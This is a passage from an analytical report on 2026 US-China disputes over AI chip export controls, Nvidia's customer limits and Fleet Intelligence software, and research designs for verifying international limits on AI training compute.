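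MOFCOM went a little further the same day. Its spokesperson said that China would take countermeasures "should the US side insist on going its own way", according to Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors*. The ministry also asked Washington to return to settling differences through consultation. In January 2025 it had promised "necessary measures" against the Diffusion rule without a condition. This time the response it threatened was stronger but depended on what Washington did next. The ministry did not say what the countermeasures would be, though the April decree against foreign extraterritorial laws would be an obvious tool.

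Two commentators quoted by Global Times gave fuller arguments. Chen Hong, who directs an institute for country and region studies at East China Normal University in Shanghai, thought the Commerce Department had acted hastily under pressure from Congress and rival departments. He called the result "extraterritorial control over global digital infrastructure". Ma Jihua, a telecoms analyst, expected higher costs for Southeast Asia's digital economy and less confidence in American suppliers. He complained that Washington could redefine any normal commercial channel as a "security loophole".

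None of the four discussed the customer checks. Guo and MOFCOM objected to the restriction and its reach abroad, and the two commentators also objected to its effects on business. Chen came closest when he criticised the exemption for American buyers as discriminatory, but he did not mention the monthly reports that come with it. His phrase about controlling digital infrastructure could include the collection of customer records, though he used it to describe the extension of controls from chips to computing services.

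The silence does not show that Beijing would tolerate such records. Sellers ask who owns a customer in order to decide whether to supply the data centre, and they refuse Chinese companies, so there is little point in objecting to the question separately from the refusal. Beijing may also prefer not to attack customer reporting in principle, since its own rare-earth rules make producers report their buyers. The officials were giving first reactions, and had probably had little time to study a 132-page document.

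The politics of the rule may do more damage than its contents. BIS said the Treasury Department and the National Security Council had written and directed it, and Politico, as cited by Global Times, reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had pushed it through. If Bessent proposed in the AI dialogue that records be kept of large training runs, his Chinese counterparts would hear the proposal from an official who had just used customer records to shut Chinese companies out of foreign data centres.

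### The end of H200 shipments and the Shenzhen meeting

On 17 November, the day of the Chinese protests, Colette Kress, then Nvidia's interim chief executive, said on an earnings call that the company had stopped shipping its licensed Hopper products to China. Global Times reported that these included the H200 but gave no reason for the halt.

The H200 licences had come closest to a deal in which China accepted checks in return for chips. The arrangement was never properly tested, but after it ended the United States was demanding more information about Chinese users while offering them fewer chips. A Chinese official who had argued for accepting the conditions would have had no benefit to point to.

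Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, the day the cloud rule took effect. Both talked about keeping AI under human control. The United States left its chip limits in place. Four days later, a reporter asked Guo about Trump's remark that Washington wanted to sell China only less advanced chips, and asked whether Beijing was in talks to buy them. Guo replied that China had already made its position on export controls clear.

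Two days before the meeting, Beijing accused Washington of breaking the leaders' understandings, yet it did not refuse to talk about AI. Chinese leaders can evidently discuss the dangers of AI while the chip dispute continues. But affirming human control, like the 2024 understanding on nuclear weapons, does not require either side to accept checks.

### Nvidia's limit on Chinese customers

Nvidia had started restricting Chinese rentals before BIS issued its rule. In November the Financial Times reported that the company had told cloud providers around the world that at least 51% of their business must come from customers outside China. TechRadar's *Nvidia targets China's AI workarounds by imposing strict limits* says that Nvidia introduced the condition verbally during the summer, through sales representatives and regional managers. The condition applies only to future contracts.

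TechRadar describes the 51% as a share of revenue, whereas Yeni Şafak's *Nvidia orders partners to cut China exposure* and Tom's Hardware describe it as a share of services. The difference could matter because Chinese customers may pay more for the same computing. One proposal would have had the Chinese developer Moonshot pay 30% to 50% more upfront than a foreign customer. A provider could then fall short of 51% by revenue while renting most of its machines to non-Chinese customers.

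Nvidia neither confirmed nor denied the report, so the only evidence is anonymous sources, five according to Yeni Şafak. The condition is still plausible because it would keep any Chinese company from being a data centre's main user, an arrangement that BIS now says has been illegal since 2023.

Nvidia's 51% condition is much looser than the BIS limit. A provider with 10,000 H100s could rent 4,900 of them to Chinese companies under Nvidia's condition, but only about 757 without a licence under the BIS rule. Nvidia's condition could still hurt small providers in Asia. One Singapore company told the Financial Times that it was difficult to find enough non-Chinese customers outside the United States.

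Mao Ning, another foreign ministry spokesperson, said she was not aware of the report and that China hoped all parties would provide a "fair, transparent and non-discriminatory business environment" for companies from every country. Her reply was much milder than the ministry's response to the BIS rule, perhaps because the condition came from a company and had not been confirmed. Her reply also concerned market access, although a provider can't prove its share of non-Chinese business without telling Nvidia something about who its customers are.

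### Compulsory Fleet Intelligence

On 30 November Nvidia announced that neoclouds, cloud providers that specialise in renting out AI chips, would have to run its Fleet Intelligence software if they were outside the United States. Chief executive Jensen Huang was due before Congress the next day. Members were pressing him about chip diversion after a scandal over his relationship with a woman alleged to have links to Chinese intelligence. Beijing called the alleged links unsubstantiated.

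The company already required Southeast Asian firms to use the software if they wanted to become official partners. The software now covers more than 100,000 chips, according to Business Standard's *Nvidia tightens AI chip export controls a day before Huang's testimony*. Tencent's lease from Oracle alone covers about as many, so the software still reaches only a small part of the world's AI chips.

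TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026) describes how Fleet Intelligence works. The data centre installs a small program, called an agent, on its servers. The agent reads operating data from the chips, but cannot change anything, and sends the data to a cloud service that Nvidia runs. Fleet Intelligence works with the Hopper, Blackwell and Vera Rubin generations. On Blackwell and Vera Rubin chips, it also uses attestation to confirm that the parts are genuine and their configuration is intact. Without attestation, the evidence from Hopper chips such as the H100 is easier to fake, because the operator controls the server that sends it.

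Nvidia sees the data first. The customer can then use the results to show BIS auditors which chips it has and where they are. Nvidia will also keep inspecting customers' sites after delivery, which could catch an operator who sends false data. TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* notes that Nvidia disclosed no enforcement procedure or penalties for refusing. Nvidia also did not say when the duty would start or exactly how it would establish a chip's location during an audit.

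The software addresses part of the case China made in 2025, when state media warned of hidden functions. Anyone can inspect the agent's code because Nvidia publishes it, and a program that only reads data can't switch off a chip. However, publishing the code doesn't let anyone inspect the chips' firmware or Nvidia's servers.

Chinese critics had feared that a tracking feature would end up serving the US government. Nvidia has now made one compulsory and named BIS audits as its purpose, which supports that part of their case. A new vice-president will also lead a team that assesses the national security risk of Nvidia's "products, services and customers". Beijing's statements on the cloud rule came before the 30 November announcement, so they were not a reply to it.

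The duty excludes American neoclouds, and its wording covers providers in Shanghai as well as in Oslo. If Beijing invoked the April decree against a Chinese provider that installed the agent, Nvidia could answer that the duty was company policy, not American law.

According to TecnoAndroid, Nvidia also promised to apply the BIS rule on remote access worldwide, because location checks miss remote customers. Together, the two measures could show where a chip is and whether its user has a Chinese owner. With billing records added, one American company and one American agency would hold much of the information needed to verify a training limit for the part of the industry outside the United States.

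### The Chip Security Act in the defence bill

By early December, congressional leaders had agreed to add the Chip Security Act to the annual defence package. Congress could make Nvidia's policy a legal duty by passing the package. If it does not do so before its term ends on 3 January 2027, sponsors will have to start again in the next Congress.

The Act would apply to exporters of covered chips, not just to specialist cloud providers that buy from Nvidia. A firm that already runs Fleet Intelligence could use it to comply. Beijing could also apply the April decree more easily, because companies could no longer call the check their own policy.

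The cloud rule may also need legislation from Congress. BIS had supported a separate bill, the Remote Access Security Act, apparently because it believed existing law did not let it regulate rented computing. WilmerHale points out that BIS now appears to be claiming that authority through the rule, without the bill. A data centre operator who loses Chinese customers could therefore argue in court that BIS has exceeded its powers. Nvidia, which has promised to apply the rule worldwide, says it supports legislation to give the rule a firm legal basis.

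## Proposals for compute checks that are not export controls, 2025 to 2026

By December 2026 the United States was collecting information about where exported chips were and who owned the companies renting them. This information would not show whether a developer had kept to a limit on training. Since 2025 researchers have published several designs for checking such limits, including a draft treaty that the United States and China would lead. Because these designs start from an agreement, they offer the fairest test of whether checks on computing power can be separated from the denial of technology.

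### What a location check cannot measure

Suppose the two countries agreed that nobody would train a model with more than 10²⁵ operations. The European Union already uses that figure in its AI Act to identify general-purpose models that pose a systemic risk, as Ansari (2026) explains in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*. A developer declares a site with 10,000 chips. Each can perform 10¹⁵ operations a second, and a training run uses 40% of that speed:

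10,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 = 4 × 10¹⁸ operations a second

10²⁵ ÷ (4 × 10¹⁸) = 2.5 million seconds, or about 29 days

By day 28 the run has used about 9.7 × 10²⁴ operations and is still legal. By day 100 it has used about 3.5 × 10²⁵, more than three times the limit. A location check on either day shows only that 10,000 chips are at the declared address. It would show the same if the developer had trained four smaller models for 25 days each, all within the limit, or had used the chips the whole time to answer customers' questions with a finished model.

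At full speed, 10,000 of these chips need at least 11.6 days to reach 10²⁵ operations, while 100 need more than three years. An inspector who knew how many chips a site had and when they were switched on could rule out a breach until that time had passed. A count is therefore nearly enough for a small site but almost useless for a large one, where inspectors need to know what the chips are doing.

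*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides the inspectors' job into four tasks. Inspectors must confirm that a developer produced its models in the way it declared, check that those models and their training comply with the rules, account for all the computing at known data centres, and establish that nobody is running a hidden data centre. Location checks help only with the last two tasks.

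The same study, which draws on 18 interviews with experts, proposes six largely independent sources of evidence. Three are technical: security functions in the chips, devices that intercept traffic between chips, and sensors that measure physical signs of activity such as power use. The others are whistleblowers, interviews with staff and national intelligence. Governments could start using the human sources with little preparation. According to the study, a determined state could probably get around the technical ones until researchers make substantial progress on them.

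### Declared data centres and the draft treaty

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) of MIRI, contains the most detailed plan for declaring and inspecting data centres. They want to stop anyone from building an AI that could destroy humanity, so they propose strict limits, banning training runs above 10²⁴ operations and requiring approval for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴. The site in the example above would reach the lower threshold in 42 minutes and the higher one in under three days. They concede that neither the US nor the Chinese government was worried enough in 2025 to sign such a treaty.

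The United States and China would be the first members of its Executive Council, which would decide by consensus. Every group of chips with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100s would have to be in a declared facility. The threshold is 16 because that many chips, running at a realistic speed, would need about a week to reach 10²² operations and two years to reach 10²⁴. Someone with a smaller, undeclared group could do some training unobserved, but could hardly complete a banned run.

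Each country would have 120 days to register these clusters, giving the location, type and number of chips and, where available, their serial numbers. It would update the register every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving any chips. American and Chinese inspectors at the site would both have to approve each monitored training run in writing.

Of the designs discussed here, physical monitoring of data centres is the closest to use, and much of it has precedents. Under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987, American and Soviet inspectors could watch the perimeters of former missile plants for 13 years, and could weigh and sometimes x-ray the vehicles leaving, without going inside. The IAEA uses more than 1,400 surveillance cameras and 23,000 seals at nuclear sites. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* rates the joint monitoring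 of data-centre fences and gates as highly feasible in under two years. Inspectors could also install their own cameras inside to check that nobody removes, adds or alters chips.

Finding undeclared sites is harder. Scher's group thinks intelligence services could probably locate data centres with around 10,000 H100s, is unsure about those with 1,000, and expects great difficulty below 100. The draft allows up to 20 challenge inspections of suspected sites a year in each country, with access within 24 hours. But the Executive Council must approve each one by consensus, so China and the United States could each veto inspections on their own territory. The two governments would then have to rely on their own intelligence.

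Watching the gates doesn't show what the chips compute, so the draft would give inspectors broad access. Before a monitored run, a developer would have to give staff of the treaty's technical body supervised access to all its training code and data. It would also have to give them copies of the partly trained model on request. These requirements are close to the "intrusive audits" that Cai Cuihong of Fudan University said in May 2026 China would refuse. American companies would presumably dislike them just as much.

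### Chips that report their own work

Attestation could answer the question in the example if chips counted their own operations. Ansari compares 20 hardware mechanisms for governing AI and finds that the ones a treaty would need most, including such operation counters, are the least developed.

Nvidia's H100 already has counters that track its operations, memory use and power. Engineers added them to find faults, and anyone who controls the chip's firmware can access them, so a government could probably falsify the totals. A more secure design encloses the AI chip and a separate processor in a tamper-proof case. The processor monitors everything that enters and leaves the chip and counts the work done. Ansari found no published working prototype of such a meter, and its effect on the chip's speed is unknown.

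Ansari expects chip companies to need between 18 months and four years to develop secure meters, and another four years for enough of the new chips to come into use. Scher's group suggests two to five years of development. Both estimates come from the January 2024 CNAS report on secure chips, so they are not fully independent. Scher's group knew of no significant progress since that report was published.

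Another proposal would scatter thousands of tiny security circuits across the chip. Each needs fewer than 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 of them would take up about 0.5% of an H100. Each circuit would block essential parts of the chip once a "usage allowance" ran out, which is a form of offline licensing. This would measure computing very reliably, but it is also the remote shutdown that Chinese regulators raised with Nvidia in 2025. A meter that only signed a total of the computing done would provide the same evidence but could not stop the chip.

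Ansari argues that such a meter need not withstand every attack, provided that an attack leaves traces an inspector can find. The IAEA's seals work on this principle, since anyone can break one but the next inspector will notice. This is a sensible standard for an agreement with regular inspections, but it offers much less protection for a chip that nobody inspects.

### Equipment that both sides can examine

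Meters built into chips leave China dependent on whoever designed the chip. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, by Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), avoids this by putting the check on the cables that connect a data centre to the outside world. It relies on hashes, short codes that a computer calculates from a piece of data. The same data always gives the same hash, but nobody can feasibly reconstruct the data from it. The procedure has four steps:

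1. A device on the cables calculates a hash of the content that enters or leaves.
2. The inspecting country receives the hashes, and the operator keeps the data.
3. Later, the inspectors pick some hashes and ask for the data behind them, which the operator sends to a separate, secure facility.
4. The facility checks that the data matches the hashes and reruns the declared work to see whether it gives the same output, without showing the data to the inspectors.

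Inspectors would not need to test everything. If the operator has misreported a fraction *p* of its records, the chance of catching at least one false record in *k* random tests is

1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ

With 3,200 tests, inspectors would have a 96% chance of detecting an operator who falsified one record in a thousand. In an example covering 100 days, a developer who claimed to have spent 72 of them answering customers' questions would need 72 days of matching questions and answers.

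The design also addresses the problem of hidden functions, which made the argument over Nvidia's H20 hard to settle. A 2026 survey that Cankaya and colleagues cite found no single way to be confident that a capable state had not tampered with a chip's design or manufacture. Their design does not need a processor that both sides trust. A passive optical splitter, which divides a beam of light without computing, lets the operator copy everything sent to the inspectors and confirm that only hashes leave the building. Both sides contribute to any random numbers the device needs, so neither can choose numbers that carry a hidden message.

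The proposal is still a schematic. The authors think a demonstration device would cost about as much as a small engineering team for a few months. A finished device would make it hard to get the results of secret training out of the data centre, but only if guards ensured that no other cable or storage device left the site. It would not stop the training itself, and it can't find hidden data centres. Rerunning AI computations exactly is an unsolved problem that the authors leave to others.

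Sensors could provide a cruder check on what happens inside. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) reports the electric current that an Nvidia H200, the chip that Washington offered to China, draws while training AI, answering queries and doing work unrelated to AI. Some recordings include training hidden among declared queries, as a cheating developer might hide it. These are tests on real hardware, but laboratory conditions are far from those in a data centre whose owner is trying to deceive inspectors.

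Software that analyzes power use, network traffic and chip activity has identified AI training with 95% accuracy across ten types of model when the operator cooperated. According to Ansari, no one has systematically tested it against operators who disguise their work, and no published study gives the false alarm rate for power readings.

### Who keeps the data

A neutral body could hold the information so that neither government saw the other's secrets. The draft treaty creates a Coalition Technical Body but requires it to pass everything it receives or generates to the United States and China, so each government would see the other's declarations. Scher and colleagues believe that both governments would insist on doing their own analysis, and they are probably right.

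Other designs release much less information. Baker and colleagues suggest small computing clusters, guarded by both sides, that would rerun a sample of the declared work and report only whether it matched. The design from Cankaya's group relies on a similar facility. Baker's group lists building these clusters as a remaining challenge, so this option is less advanced than inspecting declared sites.

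A neutral keeper would also have to control how the information was used. If a Chinese register listed serial numbers, Washington could identify American chips that had reached China illegally, trace them to the smugglers, and see how well its export controls were working. China would be giving evidence to the officials who enforce those controls in return for assurance about American training runs. An agreement could forbid that use of the register, but none of the draft's fifteen articles does.

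### Five tests

Chinese objections since 2022 suggest four questions to ask about any check on computing power, and Beijing's policy on domestic chips suggests a fifth.

- **Is it mutual?** Cai rejected systems that Washington alone defines, and the Global AI Governance Initiative opposed "unilateral coercive measures".
- **Who holds the data?** Cai objected to outsiders seeing model weights and training data, and three Fudan researchers objected to tests that only one side controls.
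- **Can it disable the chip?** This was the CAC's complaint about "remote shutdown" in July 2025.
- **Does compliance bring access or relief?** Removal from American sanctions and export-control lists was the most frequent request of Alvin Graylin's Chinese contacts.
- **Does it cover Chinese-made chips?** Beijing has reportedly told state-funded data centres to use only Chinese chips. A check that exists only in American chips would miss more and more of China's computing.

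| Check | Mutual? | Who holds the data? | Can it disable the chip? | Access or relief? | Chinese-made chips? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip Security Act location checks | No, exported chips only | Companies and the US Commerce Department | Not required | Possibly, through a yearly review of export rules | No |
| Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence | No, providers outside the United States only | Nvidia, then BIS auditors | No | Continued supply | No |
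| November 2026 cloud rule | No | Chip sellers and BIS | No, but BIS can refuse a licence | A small amount of rented computing | No |
| Offline licences from one government | No | The government issuing them | Yes | The chip keeps working | No |
| Draft treaty | Yes | A joint body, which tells both powers everything | Yes, if both powers agree | Chips presumed approved, chipmaking tools not | Yes |
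| Meters inside chips | If the agreement makes them so | Whoever the agreement names | Depends on the design | Only if the agreement grants it | Only if Chinese makers install them |
| Hashing device on network cables | If the agreement makes it so | The operator, with hashes going to the other side | No | Only if the agreement grants it | Yes |
| Power and current sensors | If the agreement makes them so | Whoever the agreement names | No | Only if the agreement grants it | Yes, once engineers have measured each type |

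None of the American measures is mutual, and none covers Chinese-made chips. Amending them would not help much, because there is no reason for export law to count chips in Virginia or chips that Huawei makes. The designs for agreements do better, but several answers in the table need explaining.

The hardest proposal for Beijing to accept is the draft treaty's power to disable chips. The Executive Council could use it only by consensus, so Washington could not shut down a Chinese data centre alone. Baker and colleagues likewise recommend requiring several parties to approve any enforcement action. But the off switch would still be in the chip, and Beijing would have to trust that the hardware required its consent. The CAC's summons of Nvidia showed that this trust was missing for chips designed in California. In their notes on countries leaving the treaty, Scher's group also mentions mutual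 kill switches, which would let either country permanently shut off the other's clusters. These would apply equally to both countries but still do what Chinese critics feared. The group left them out of the draft itself.

Under the draft, sales of AI chips between members would carry a presumption of approval, a large improvement on China's position in 2026. But the treaty's technical body would give that approval, and no article obliges Washington to repeal its own licence rules. Sales of chipmaking equipment would need the consent of both powers, even between members. Scher's group worries that a country might join, build up its chip industry and then leave. China could therefore buy chips but would still need American agreement to buy the machines that make them, which its officials appeared to care about most in April 2026.

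The draft would also restrict research into better chips and better ways of making them, and the Executive Council could cap yearly production. These limits would apply to everyone, but China's chipmakers are behind and would lose the chance to catch up. But the paper also lists the loss of the American lead in AI among the treaty's costs, since American developers would have to stop too.

Beijing might prefer checks that don't cover Chinese-made chips. To locate chips, Scher's group would collect sales records from Huawei as well as from Nvidia and AMD. The United States would need Huawei's records to know how much computing power China had, but they would also show how many advanced chips China can make, which would help officials decide what to restrict next. The hashing device avoids part of this problem because it checks the traffic of a whole site, regardless of who made the chips.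 Every large site would need one, though, so somebody would still have to count the sites.

### The dispute over chips for safety

For a Chinese government, the most obvious way to separate compute checks from efforts to deny China chips would be for Washington to relax its chip controls in return for China accepting the checks. American experts disagreed sharply over such a trade when the two governments restarted their AI dialogue in May 2026.

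In *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation*, Singer (2026) of the Carnegie Endowment, a Washington think tank, says the United States should reject any "chips for safety" deal, as it did in 2024. He thinks a grand bargain to end competition over AI is neither realistic nor desirable. He says the Geneva talks failed because the Americans came to discuss extreme risks, while the Chinese sent foreign-policy experts who wanted export controls lifted. This is a little too simple, since China's delegation also included officials from the CAC and the science and industry ministries. Singer wants the two governments to begin with methods for testing models, because both countries now take the most extreme risks seriously.

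MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) would also keep export controls out of the talks altogether, as they explain in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, published by Brookings. They warn Washington not to use safety talks to hold back Chinese models, for instance by pressing China to give up open-source releases. Under their proposal, each side would share what it knows about risks and then act for its own reasons. They cite the 2024 statement on nuclear weapons, in which neither country made its restraint depend on the other's.

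This approach would separate safety from technology denial quite cleanly, but it would leave no role for compute checks, because a country that limits itself for its own reasons has made no promise for others to verify. MacCarthy and Schonander accept this, since they don't think the talks should aim for a binding treaty or even shared norms.

MacCarthy and Schonander quote Chris McGuire, who worked on chip controls in the Biden administration, as seeking agreements that would put "some constraints on China's development of AI" and modest ones on American capabilities. He would leave export controls out of the talks and tighten them at the same time. The news site Domino Theory reported in May 2026 that he thinks a bigger lead would let the United States write the AI rules it prefers and then press China to adopt them. The AI company Anthropic also supports tighter controls, arguing that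 if Chinese models catch up, companies in both countries will rush their releases and governments will hesitate to regulate.

Paul Triolo, a consultant who has criticised the export controls since the Biden years, replied that Anthropic had not explained how cooperation on safety could survive tighter controls. He wrote that a strategy portraying Chinese progress as the product of theft and loopholes "will make technical safety dialogue harder, not easier". Sebastian Mallaby of the Council on Foreign Relations said Washington should consider loosening the controls in exchange for a safety pact. He regards them as an act of aggression that has not stopped China from building powerful AI.

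McGuire's argument has some support. Bessent said he doubted China would be having the same discussions if the United States were not ahead, and Beijing kept talking after each new restriction. But China's willingness to talk under pressure is weak evidence that it would also accept inspectors.

Triolo's argument depends on a prediction about Chinese behaviour that fits the order of events in 2025 and 2026 reasonably well. American tracking proposals came before the CAC's summons, and the Fudan researchers wrote that testing H200s in the United States had increased Chinese fears of tampering. However, Beijing's wish to support Huawei would also explain some of China's conduct.

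### The case that separation is impossible

Ansari warns that hardware-based governance is feasible only while a few companies dominate chipmaking, and that this period may end before engineers finish the mechanisms a treaty needs. Beijing is spending heavily to end its reliance on those companies, so a Chinese official could reasonably conclude that checks built into chips would work only while that reliance lasts.

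The proposals reinforce that suspicion. Scher's group recommends measures that governments could begin immediately, including tracking AI chips, setting up a US government group to introduce location checks, and keeping advanced chips and their supply chains in "a small group of countries". O'Gara and colleagues hope hardware checks could reduce the need for export controls, but they also describe using location reports to deactivate chips in countries under those controls. The US government would probably have used these tools against Chinese companies for years before it offered to share them.

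Even if an agreement forbade using a register of Chinese data centres for export enforcement, American officials would still know what was in it when they decided on the next restriction. Chinese officials have reason to expect this, since BIS has changed its interpretation of its own rules, and Graylin's contacts doubted that the United States would honour an agreement at all.

Among Chinese writers, the Fudan researchers come closest to this view. They argue that one-sided testing means accepting American authority. Cai raises a similar concern in warning against turning AI security into an all-purpose justification. But both objected to checks that Washington controls, and neither argued that a jointly run check would be just as bad.

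### The case that separation is possible

The Cold War provides the best evidence that a country can accept verification while under export controls. The Soviet Union accepted American inspectors at a missile plant under the 1987 INF Treaty, even though Western governments were still restricting sales of semiconductors, advanced computers and other technology to the Soviet bloc through a joint body called CoCom. It did so because the treaty limited both sides' missiles and let it inspect American sites too.

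The comparison is imperfect because the Soviet Union did not buy its missiles from the United States, so inspecting them did not help enforce CoCom's embargo. In AI, inspectors would be counting the same goods that Washington refuses to sell, which makes the choice of design important. A hashing device or a current sensor works on a Huawei chip as well as on an Nvidia one, does not have to be made in America or connected to BIS, and cannot switch anything off. Chinese and American engineers could each build the units that monitor the other country's data centres, and each side could examine the other's units before installation.

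Verification might also give Washington a reason to relax its controls. Baker and colleagues argue that if governments could check how exported chips were used, they might replace bans on whole countries with narrower rules, and American companies could sell more. The exemption for certain recommender systems in the November 2026 cloud rule was a small step in this direction.

Chinese support for compute checks that are not export controls came from scientists before the Chip Security Act made chip mechanisms a public dispute. Andrew Yao's signature on the 2024 Venice statement shows that at least one prominent Chinese scientist could consider such mechanisms separately from American trade policy.

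A first exchange of information would need no new hardware. In an early stage of the plan that Scher's group sketches, the two governments would give each other notice of very large training runs and confidential yearly accounts of their most consequential AI systems, including the locations and capacities of the data centres that run them. China's industry ministry is already building a register that could supply part of its account. The United States revoked its reporting rule for large training runs in January 2025, and the records it has collected since then are mostly about chips in other countries. It would have to start collecting domestic records before it could offer China an equal exchange.
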